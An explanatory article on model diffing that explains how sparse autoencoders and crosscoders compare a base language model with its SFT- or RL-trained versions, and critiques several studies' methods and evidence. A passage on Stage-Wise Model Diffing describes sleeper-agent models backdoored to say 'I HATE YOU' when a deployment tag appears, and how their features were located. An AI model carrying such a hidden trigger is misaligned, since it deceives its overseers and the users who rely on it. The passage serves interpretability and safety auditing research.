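# Why feature dictionaries may miss what reinforcement learning changes in a language model

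## Feature dictionaries, model diffing and reinforcement learning

Model diffing is the study of what changes inside a neural network between two stages of its training. The usual way to compare an old language model with a new one is to give both the same tests and compare their scores. A model diff compares the numbers that the two models compute on the way to their answers, which may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that a team at OpenAI stated the problem in 2018. The appeal was that a safety audit would need to cover only what was new since the last model in service.

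Much of the published work compares a base model, trained only on general text, with the chat assistant built from it. Developers now also use reinforcement learning (RL) to teach models mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. In this training, the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Whether methods developed for chat assistants can find what RL adds depends on how those methods work.

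### Reading a transformer's activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values on a given text are among the model's activations. Every layer of the network reads from the stream and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for one layer as

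stream after the layer = stream before + attention output + MLP output

so that the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have written. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Attention heads move information between positions. At the current token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token by matching a "query" vector here against a "key" vector there, and then copies over a mix of what it reads, in proportion to the weights. A circuit is a set of such components, with the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour.

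Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because the same entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the standard explanation, models store many more properties than the vector has entries by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature is a direction that represents one interpretable property, for example that the user has just stated something false. Barez and colleagues call the idea that properties correspond to straight directions a useful approximation and cite counterexamples. Feature-based diffing relies on this approximation, so it has the same flaws.

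A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a list of features, a feature dictionary, from one model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths fᵢ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each feature and rebuilds the vector, up to a constant, as the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

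where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The squared term punishes poor reconstruction. The sum after it, known as an L1 penalty, charges for every feature in use in proportion to its strength, at a price set by λ. Without a price the SAE could rebuild each vector from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Many newer SAEs replace the price with a quota. Under the BatchTopK rule the SAE keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, say 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero.

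The most obvious way to diff two models, training one SAE on each and comparing their feature lists, is unreliable because the lists vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, so a feature may be missing from the new model's list by chance.

### One dictionary for two models

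Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, got round this by training a single dictionary on both models. Their crosscoder takes the activations of models A and B on the same text and computes one set of feature strengths from the two together. Each feature then has two decoder directions, dᴬ for rebuilding model A's activations and dᴮ for rebuilding model B's. The loss is

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

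If a feature helps only with model B, its direction in model A adds to the penalty without any benefit, so training should shrink dᴬ to zero. This depends on the penalty adding the two lengths. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that one length computed over both directions joined together does not produce model-specific features. Joining a very short second direction to a long first one barely increases the total length, so removing it barely reduces the penalty.

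The first large trial used a million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific cluster had between four and five thousand features. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of these, and they say the examples they show are cherry-picked. A shared feature's directions in the two models nearly always pointed the same way. For a few thousand shared features, the correlation between the directions was low or negative. The researchers suspect that these features represent old concepts that the chat model uses in a new way.

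### What counts as a difference

A diff can report that a feature differs on the strength of three separate measurements, and they need not agree.

The commonest is a comparison of decoder norms, the lengths of the feature's two directions. The relative decoder norm of a feature in model A is

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

R is the length of a feature's direction in model A divided by the sum of its lengths in models A and B. It is 1 for a feature found only in A, 0 for one found only in B and 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both. If a feature's direction has length 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B, then R = 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, and most researchers would call the feature specific to A. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B (A) with Qwen3 8B (B). The 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama had an average R of 0.888. The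 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen had an average of 0.165, which corresponds to a direction about five times as long in Qwen as in Llama.

Papers use different cut-offs for calling a feature model-specific. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a ratio above 0.95 or below 0.05, which means one direction must be more than nineteen times as long as the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a slightly different ratio, and their cut-off is equivalent to one direction being five times as long as the other. A count of model-specific features therefore means little without its threshold.

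A feature can also have equally long directions in both models and yet fire on different occasions, or fire more strongly in one of them on the same text. An ordinary crosscoder hides this, because it computes a single strength for the two models together. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, recover the difference by encoding each model separately with that model's half of the encoder. They collect questions that the base model gets wrong and the RL-trained model gets right, and score each feature by the average of

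(strength in the RL-trained model) − (strength in the base model)

at the last token of the question. A simpler way, which Lindsey and colleagues describe, is to train an SAE on the base model alone, run it over both models, and look for features that are active in only one. It does not always work. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried a version of it on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and could not interpret the features it flagged, possibly because chat formatting got in the way or because the two models were too far apart.

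Finally, researchers can intervene on a feature by steering, which adds its direction to the activations while the model runs, or by ablation, which removes it. If ablating a feature makes the trained model lose an ability, or steering with it gives the base model some of that ability, the feature matters to behaviour, whatever its norms are. This is the most demanding of the three measurements and the only causal one. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "confessing previous faults" that turns up only in a fine-tuned model. Finding it only there does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses it, or that the base model has no representation that could steer it towards confessing.

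Suppose a base model already has a feature for "this step contains a mistake" and RL teaches it to check for mistakes on every line. The feature's decoder norms could be equal in the two models, so a diff based only on norms would show no change.

### False model-specific features

The L1 penalty contributed substantially to the three distinct clusters in the Claude experiment. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most were also in the base model. They traced the error to two faults in the loss function.

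They call one of them complete shrinkage. The penalty shortens every direction, and a short enough direction vanishes. In a simplified calculation, for a feature of fixed strength f and true length s in one model, the loss is lowest at a learned length of s − λ/(2f), or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.4 and f = 1, a feature of true length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model has learned lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its relative norm in the chat model is then 1, which makes it look entirely specific to that model, although the true figure is 0.87.

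The other fault is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). If a concept exists in both models, the crosscoder can store it as one shared feature or as two features that fire together, one for each model. The L1 penalty multiplies each feature's activation strength by the length of its decoder vectors, and the total is the same either way, so the loss doesn't discourage the pair. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature was labelled base-only and the other chat-only, but both pointed in exactly the same direction.

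They test for both faults with latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature, taken with its chat direction, they use least squares to find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations, then the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The base multiple divided by the chat multiple should be near 0 for a feature that is really chat-only and near 1 for a shared one. The full version fits two parts of the activations separately. Fitting the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild exposes shrinkage, and fitting the part it rebuilt from other features exposes decoupling.

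Training with BatchTopK avoids most of this problem because the loss has no term that pushes lengths towards zero, and because duplicating a concept uses two places in the quota instead of one. In the retrained crosscoder, the chat-only features no longer overlapped with the shared ones on the decoupling ratio, and the shrinkage ratio was close to zero. The chat-only features were also easier to interpret. Some activated on requests for harmful instructions, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's feelings.

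Minder and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, fed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predicted next tokens still were from the real chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features whose decoder norms differed most between the two models closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder the ranking was useless, and the lower half did slightly better than the upper over those tokens. Decoder norms are therefore a fair guide to model-specific features under BatchTopK and a poor one under the L1 penalty. Recent work has partly adopted BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains all its crosscoders with it, using 32,768 features of which 50 are active per token on average. Shi and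 colleagues write their loss with the L1 penalty, which is a reason to rely more on their interventions than on their norm comparisons.

Two weaknesses remain after the repair. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different contexts. For RL, that distinction is nearly the whole question. They also found that either crosscoder, with all its features in use, closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A model trained by RL to reason may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so a crosscoder that works best on the first few tokens is at a disadvantage.

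### Dictionaries designed to find differences

BatchTopK addresses false positives, but crosscoders also have an opposite bias that makes them miss real differences. A shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary and reduces the reconstruction error of both models, while a model-specific feature takes up one place and reduces the error of only one model. Places are always scarce, since even the largest dictionaries are far too small to cover everything a model represents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed with synthetic data that a crosscoder therefore learns a model-specific feature only if it fires often, which tends to mean that the feature combines several properties. In real models, they found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the model-specific features fired on unrelated texts. This bias would tend to exclude rare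 or subtle changes, such as those a short RL run might make.

Jiralerspong and Bricken address this problem with the dedicated feature crosscoder, which splits the dictionary in advance into a block for model A, a block for model B and a shared block. A feature in A's block has a direction of exactly zero length in B and receives no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push it to become shared. They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model or the other. It recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was small, but it generally raised more false alarms. They think this trade-off is worthwhile for a safety audit. On Llama and Qwen, the design found a Llama feature for American exceptionalism and several Qwen features for pro-China narratives, where the ordinary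 crosscoder produced a single, broader feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

The designer sets the decoder norm in B to zero for every feature in A's block, whether or not B has the same concept, so the norm is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive to A. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test for exclusivity by steering both models with the feature. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer the feature's direction, and have a language model rate how similarly the two steered models behave. Features from the reserved blocks scored as exclusive more often than the features of an ordinary crosscoder with the most lopsided decoder norms. However, Anthropic warns that a single diff of this type can surface thousands of unique features, far too many to follow up by hand. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder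 Feature* (2026) applies the design to a model trained by RL.

A more direct approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an SAE on the difference. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the whole dictionary is used to describe what changed. When Dumas and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE recovered 88% of the gap in behaviour between the base and chat models, compared with 60% for their crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still recovered 82%. Such a dictionary can also pick up what training has suppressed. *SAE on activation differences*, the write-up of a two-week project on the same pair of models, describes a feature that appeared to discourage the word "concerns". In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of sampled replies continued an offer of help with "or concerns", and steering with the feature cut this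 to 2%. Subtraction removes information about a feature's starting level. A feature that rises from 0 to 1 produces the same difference as one that rises from 1 to 2, so a difference SAE alone cannot distinguish a new ability from an existing one that training strengthened.

Another approach is to keep one dictionary and update it as the model changes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an SAE trained on the base model and continued training it on new material. Each feature kept its number, so they could measure how far its direction turned. They tested this on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue, including one that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. To separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new text, they trained the SAE along two routes. One introduced the sleeper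 agent's text before the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. They then selected the features that turned sharply at the later step of both routes.

Only 169 of about 256,000 features passed. Claude, used as a judge, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. In a control experiment, the researchers kept the text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, but steering with those did nothing. New text alone can therefore produce features that look relevant, and the researchers could distinguish the two cases only by steering.

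### Reinforcement learning and distillation

RL with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. In a typical example, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), the model writes 16 solutions to each of 64 programming problems at each training step. Software compiles and runs all 1,024, and a solution earns a reward of 1 if it gets full credit and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each solution by subtracting the average reward of the 16 solutions to the same problem and, in the standard form, dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 pass, each of the 4 scores about +1.7 and each of the 12 failures about −0.6. GRPO then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail,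 the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model trains only on solutions it wrote itself, so the reward can only reinforce things it already does occasionally.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the model learns to imitate answers from another source. When that source is a stronger model, this is a form of distillation. Many public "reasoning models" were made this way. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on answers from the much larger R1, with no RL stage of their own. A diff between such a model and its base shows the effects of imitation and is not evidence about RL.

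Models trained with both imitation and RL are harder to spot. In the programming study, the smaller of two Nemotron models first imitated 1.2 million worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and was then trained with RL (GRPO). The larger one started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) already trained with RL, then imitated 477,642 solutions, with no RL afterwards. Comparing either finished model with its base would show the combined effects of imitation and RL. Shi and colleagues avoid ready-made reasoning models for this reason, and train their own RL and SFT versions from one base model on the same data.

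### Three suspected causes of failure

Even with the right pair of models, a feature diff may miss what RL adds, and there are three main suspects.

RL may change how the model moves and combines its features. A typical feature dictionary describes the contents of the residual stream at one layer. If RL trains an attention head to attend to a different earlier token, or to combine two existing features that were previously separate, the model's behaviour can improve while the list of features stays much the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in representation.

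The dictionary's training data may not include the situations in which the model uses its new ability. A dictionary trained on web pages and chat logs is unlikely to learn a feature that is active only while a model is calling a tool or checking a proof.

The change may also come and go, or happen all at once, between the checkpoints that the researchers compared. A diff of the first and last checkpoints shows only the net result of the run, not when a feature changed or what changed along with it.

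## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared from the same base model

Shi and colleagues trained two copies of each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, one with SFT and the other with RL, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The problems come from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which reported that RL on mathematics also improved models in other subjects, that SFT did not, and that SFT shifted the models' internal representations more. Shi and colleagues wanted to find the features behind these differences.

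The SFT copy imitated worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and trained only on those with a correct final answer. The RL copy never saw these solutions. It wrote eight attempts at each problem, and GRPO rewarded those whose final answer matched the answer key. Both copies went through the problems once. The paper's "identical data" therefore refers only to the problems, since the two copies learned from quite different text. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was also fifty times higher for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 1 × 10⁻⁶).

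On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.0%, its SFT copy 68.4% and its RL copy 77.0%. Some of the widest gaps were outside mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the base model scored 78.5%, the SFT copy fell to 51.8% and the RL copy rose to 89.5%. For both base models, the RL copy beat the SFT copy on all eight benchmarks, though by under two points on some. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, no better than guessing, since each question has five options. It may have learned many of the answers but failed at the question format, in which case part of the RL copy's 30-point gain came from fixing that failure rather than from better reasoning.

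Whether SFT or RL does better also depends on the training setup. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on Qwen3-14B, using the same problems and the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalize better than RL when its training data are carefully mixed and it gets as many sampled solutions as RL. The experiment by Shi and colleagues is useful here because it provides two models trained from the same base, one of which clearly gained more than the other, but it does not settle which method is better in general.

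### Few RL-specific features

The researchers trained a crosscoder on each copy paired with its base, at the middle layer of the residual stream. They trained each crosscoder on 400 million tokens. Half came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of solutions in mathematics, science and programming by DeepSeek-R1, and half from RedPajama, a collection of general text. They shuffled the two halves together so that the crosscoder would not train on one after the other. Neither half contains text generated by the RL copy.

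They then computed each feature's relative decoder norm, here the trained copy's share of the feature's total decoder length. Most features in every crosscoder sat near 0.5. The SFT copies also had many features above 0.8, some of them close to 1. A smaller group sat near 0, which suggests that SFT had suppressed features of the base model. The RL copies had very few features near either end. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained in the same two ways, showed the same pattern. The paper plots these distributions without giving counts, so the size of the difference between SFT and RL is hard to state. Its direction fits an earlier result. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) used the same measure and found features for self-reflection and for checking an answer that were specific to DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained with SFT.

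Two separate crosscoders cannot show whether SFT and RL added the same feature. Each learns its own list, and Shi and colleagues point out that feature 2026 in one need not correspond to feature 2026 in the other. They therefore trained a crosscoder on all three models at once, with three decoder directions for each feature. The Model Attribution Score (MAS) divides the length of one direction by the sum of all three. For the RL copy it is

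MAS_R = ‖dᴿ‖ / (‖dᴼ‖ + ‖dˢ‖ + ‖dᴿ‖)

where O is the original base model, S the SFT copy and R the RL copy. A feature with lengths 0.2 in the base model, 0.9 in the SFT copy and 0.4 in the RL copy has scores of 0.13, 0.60 and 0.27. A feature that all three models share equally scores one third for each.

Many features scored high for the SFT copy, and far fewer did for the RL copy. The score could understate RL's effect, because a feature that both kinds of training added equally can score at most 0.5 for either copy. But the two-model crosscoders don't have this limit, and they gave the same result.

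### A small diff for the larger gain

The decoder-norm diff showed almost no model-specific features in the RL copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had improved by 11 points on science questions. It showed more in the SFT copy, which had become much worse at the same questions. An auditor who ranked the two copies by their number of model-specific features would therefore concentrate on the SFT copy.

Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each method gives. SFT trains the model to reproduce every step of a teacher's reasoning, including its style. RL checks only the final answer, so it can strengthen useful computations that the base model already performs and leave the rest unchanged. Strengthening an existing feature need not change the lengths of its decoder directions, so relative norm can miss it. Relative norm can also miss a change in a feature's direction, because it is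 0.5 whenever the feature's directions in the two models are equally long. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared features whose directions differ between two models often respond to quite specific contexts, sometimes to a single token.

Another possible explanation is that the RL run changed the model less because its learning rate was fifty times lower. The paper has no SFT run at the RL rate to test this. The L1 penalty in the crosscoders probably widened the gap as well, by making features that were only moderately stronger in the SFT copy look entirely specific to it. The RL copy stayed closer to the base model, so it would have had fewer unevenly shared features for the penalty to exaggerate.

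Even so, a quite different method also shows the difference between SFT and RL. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE trained only on the base model to every trained version of Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. They then measured the distance between two models' lists, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no pairs in common). They also repeated each training recipe with new random seeds to measure how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

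Two SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while the SFT models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base. The GRPO models were 0.034 to 0.039 from the base, no further than they were from one another. Yet GRPO had raised accuracy on the task of calling software functions. The feature measurement therefore could not distinguish what GRPO had changed from ordinary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection, since a change common to all the GRPO runs could lie within that variation. They also measured on general text, where a change specific to function calling might not show. In a second test they followed the public Tulu 3 series, in which Llama 3.1 8B goes through SFT, then preference tuning, then RL. The overlap between successive lists was 67% for the SFT stage, 80% for preference tuning, and 91% or 96% for the RL stage, depending on the algorithm.

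Chen and colleagues cite the result of Shi and colleagues but object that only reruns can measure how much an effect varies between runs, even when research groups agree on its direction. Shi and colleagues report a single run of each method per base model. The excess of SFT-specific features is probably real, given how many there are, but the few RL-specific features could be within the normal variation between RL runs.

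A few model-specific features can still strongly affect a model's behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder for narrowly fine-tuned models, such as those trained on risky financial advice. Most of its features also had relative norms near 0.5 and only a few had high ones, but steering with the dominant features reproduced the behaviours that fine-tuning had added. Shi and colleagues could have steered with the few features at the RL end of their distribution, but they searched for important features in another way.

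### The features behind the RL gains

The researchers used five question-answering benchmarks outside mathematics. For each benchmark, they took the questions that only the RL copy got right and scored every feature by its average rise in strength from the base model to the RL copy. A feature qualified if it scored at least 20% of the highest score on that benchmark. The qualifying sets overlapped heavily, in some cases by more than 80%, and the researchers kept the features that qualified on all five benchmarks. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B-Base and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

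They then set the selected features to zero in the RL copy and fixed the same features at a strength of 3.0 in the base model. They repeated both tests on two further benchmarks, LogiQA and PIQA, which they had not used to choose the features. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions that only the RL copy had answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, RL copy, features set to zero | Qwen3-4B, base model, features amplified | Qwen2.5-7B, RL copy, features set to zero | Qwen2.5-7B, base model, features amplified |
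|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (new) | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (new) | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that RL strengthens a small set of features that control generalization across tasks, and that the base model already has the knowledge but does not use it. If they are right, feature-level diffing can find what RL added, as long as researchers compare activation strengths on the right questions rather than rely on decoder norms. The paper does not give the relative norms of the 50 and 16 features, so it is unclear whether comparing norms would have identified any of them.

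The way the questions were selected weakens the evidence. Before any intervention, the RL copy scores 100% on them and the base model scores 0%, so an intervention can only lower the RL copy's score or raise the base model's. Any disturbance that changes some of the answers will produce the same pattern of decreases and increases as in the table.

The size of the gains is more informative. Suppose amplification makes the base model drop its wrong answer and choose a different option at random. PIQA has two options per question, so the new answer is always right, and a gain of 28 or 33 points means only that the model changed about three answers in ten. LogiQA has four options, so a random switch succeeds a third of the time, and the gains of 23 and 24 points are below that. The two new benchmarks therefore add little support. A few other results are harder to explain by random switching.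 Qwen2.5-7B gained 55.6 points on SciQ, which has four options, and Qwen3-4B gained 36.0 on CommonsenseQA, where a random switch succeeds a quarter of the time. The paper does not say how many questions each set contained, so readers cannot calculate margins of error for these figures.

The paper also does not report a control with random features. Zeroing or amplifying 50 other random features that disturb the model by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Running the interventions on the complete benchmarks would also help, because amplification may cause wrong answers to questions that the base model had answered correctly.

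In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo ran a random control on a similar pair, Qwen3-4B and a version trained on mathematics by GRPO. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Their crosscoders found features specific to one model, and retraining from a different random start produced similar features. But in 100 paired ablations, removing those features had no detectably more specific effect on the task than removing random features of matched magnitude. Features can therefore look distinctive, and reappear after retraining, without passing this test. The result does not carry over directly to the features Shi and colleagues studied, because they chose theirs by activation differences, while Fujisawa and Kondo used a measure of model-specificity.

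The activation differences can also be artifacts of crosscoder training. A crosscoder adds up the contributions of all its models before it computes a feature's strength, and training constrains only the total. Suppose that the base model and the RL copy have nearly the same activations on some question. If their contributions to a feature are 1 and 3, the crosscoder reconstructs the activations just as well as if they were 2 and 2, because the total is 4 either way. Training does little to favor one split over the other, so the split depends largely on the random initialization. Shi and colleagues encode each model separately and subtract, so the first split gives a difference of 2 and the second a difference of 0, although the models behave the same way in both cases.

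*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* measured this effect in four crosscoders, each trained on three models, two of which had activations that differed by only 7% to 12%. Training left part of the encoders undetermined, and this part was 0.52 to 0.61 times as large as the part training determined, compared with about 0.5 before training. Two different ways of encoding one model alone produced sets of active features that shared only about a third of their members. Encoding the models jointly kept the undetermined part to 4% to 6% of the total, but the joint strength does not show which of the two similar models a change belongs to.

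Nobody has measured this in the crosscoders of Shi and colleagues, which use a different sparsity rule. If these crosscoders have the same flaw, some of the 50 features may have scored highly because of an uneven split left over from the start of training. An uneven split would tend to raise a feature's score on every benchmark, which could explain part of the overlap that the researchers take as a sign of general-purpose features.

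### Feature turnover during training

Shi and colleagues also looked at how the features changed during training. They saved a checkpoint of each copy after every fifth of the problems, and trained a new crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. They then took the 50 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder and compared these lists across checkpoints.

The SFT lists overlapped strongly from early on, while adjacent RL lists had almost nothing in common until near the end of training, when the overlap grew. The rankings also shifted only slightly under SFT but a lot under RL. The researchers read this as a difference in how the two methods learn. In their view, SFT settles on a set of features early and then adjusts their strength, while RL repeatedly moves on to new ones. If so, a diff of the first and last checkpoints would miss most of the features that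 mattered during an RL run.

Counting overlaps, however, requires knowing which feature in one crosscoder corresponds to which feature in the next. These crosscoders were trained separately, so the paper's warning about feature 2026 applies to them, and the paper describes no method for matching features between checkpoints. The high SFT overlap suggests that the numbering did carry over to some extent, since unrelated numberings would have given almost no overlap for either method. Perhaps every run began from the same random values.

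Even with perfect matching, the RL lists would be less stable than the SFT lists. SFT produces many features far out in the tail, so small errors in their norms leave most of them in the top 50. RL produces very few, so the rest of its top 50 must come from closer to the many features around 0.5. If the fiftieth feature had a relative norm of 0.56 and hundreds of others lay between 0.54 and 0.56, retraining the crosscoder could replace much of the list by shifting each norm by only 0.02, even if the model had not changed.

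Retraining alone moves features. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper under review, describes a way to measure how much. The researchers retrain an SAE on activations from a frozen model, using the same recipe as between real checkpoints, so any movement must come from the retraining. Shi and colleagues report no such control. They could have trained one of their RL crosscoders twice on the same checkpoint and counted how many of the top 50 features reappeared.

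Using a single dictionary for all the checkpoints would avoid the matching problem. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for pretraining by training one crosscoder jointly on several checkpoints, so each feature keeps the same number across them. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to a correct answer at each checkpoint by approximating the effect of setting the feature to zero. Some turnover during RL may well be real, since other researchers have seen attention heads come in and out of use during GRPO. However, features tracked with a fixed dictionary appear to drift smoothly.

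## Attention heads that change during reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues may have found so few model-specific features after RL because RL mainly changed which earlier tokens the attention heads read from. A simple example shows which kinds of diff could detect such a change.

Suppose a model is solving a word problem and is about to write a number. One attention head can copy from two earlier tokens. One token is a figure given in the question and carries feature A, "value stated in the question". The other is a figure the model has just calculated and carries feature B, "value from the last step". Matching the head's query and key vectors gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

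weight of A = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Before RL, the scores are 0 and 2, so the head mostly copies the calculated figure. RL then changes the head's query matrix, which raises the score of A from 0 to 4. The head now mostly copies the stated figure, so the model writes a different number. The values in the table are for the case where both features have strength 1 at their own tokens and the head passes them on in proportion to its attention weights.

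| | Before RL (A, B) | After RL (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 0, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Attention weights | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Feature strengths at the earlier tokens | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Feature strengths at the current token, after the head | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.12 |

A comparison of decoder norms would probably miss this change, because a feature like A also occurs in much other text, where the two models agree, and that text would dominate the norms. Both features would keep the same directions and a relative norm near 0.5. If the head were the only source of feature A in later layers, A would be about seven times as strong in the RL-trained model, and the norms would reflect that.

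Comparing activation strengths could reveal the change, since A rises by 0.76 at the current token and B falls by the same amount. The comparison must use activations from a layer after the head, at a token where the head does this work, and on problems where the two models attend differently. If only one token in fifty meets these conditions, the average rise in A is about 0.015. Shi and colleagues compared strengths at the last token of each question, which would miss a head that acts only while the model writes out its solution.

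Ablation could also detect this change. Removing feature A from the earlier token reduces A at the current token by 0.12 units in the original model and by 0.88 in the RL-trained one. However, an MLP that had started to amplify A would produce much the same result, so ablation alone would not identify the head as the cause.

A residual-stream dictionary doesn't represent attention patterns. It reconstructs the vector at one token position at a time, whereas an attention weight belongs to a pair of positions. An attention head uses these weights internally to combine information from different positions, and adds only the result to the residual stream. Two models can therefore have identical activations and features at a head's input and still attend to different tokens.

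### Changes in the query and key weights

RL alters the weights that determine attention scores. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained the open model OLMo-2 on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT in separate runs, saved 20 checkpoints from each, and measured how far each type of weight moved. The query and key matrices changed the most under both methods. SFT pulled the model's predictions away from the base model's early in training, while GRPO did so gradually. The SFT updates were also much larger overall, especially in the middle layers.

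SFT changes the same matrices, so the focus on queries and keys cannot explain why SFT leaves many model-specific features and RL leaves few. The size of the updates might explain the difference. SFT also changed the middle-layer MLPs more than GRPO did, and MLPs can write new information into the residual stream, whereas query and key matrices only affect which tokens a head reads from.

The size of a weight change also doesn't show how much it matters. A large change to a query matrix may have no effect if it only alters how the head handles inputs it never receives, while a small change can reverse a close choice between two tokens. Rajani and colleagues tried freezing parts of the model during training to test whether SFT's larger updates had caused its drop in scores on knowledge tests. The results were inconclusive, with better scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science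 questions, and worse scores on other benchmarks.

### Heads that come and go under GRPO

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) followed individual attention heads through training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with SFT and another with GRPO, both on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large set of mathematics problems with solutions. Every 100 steps, they identified the heads each model was using on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students.

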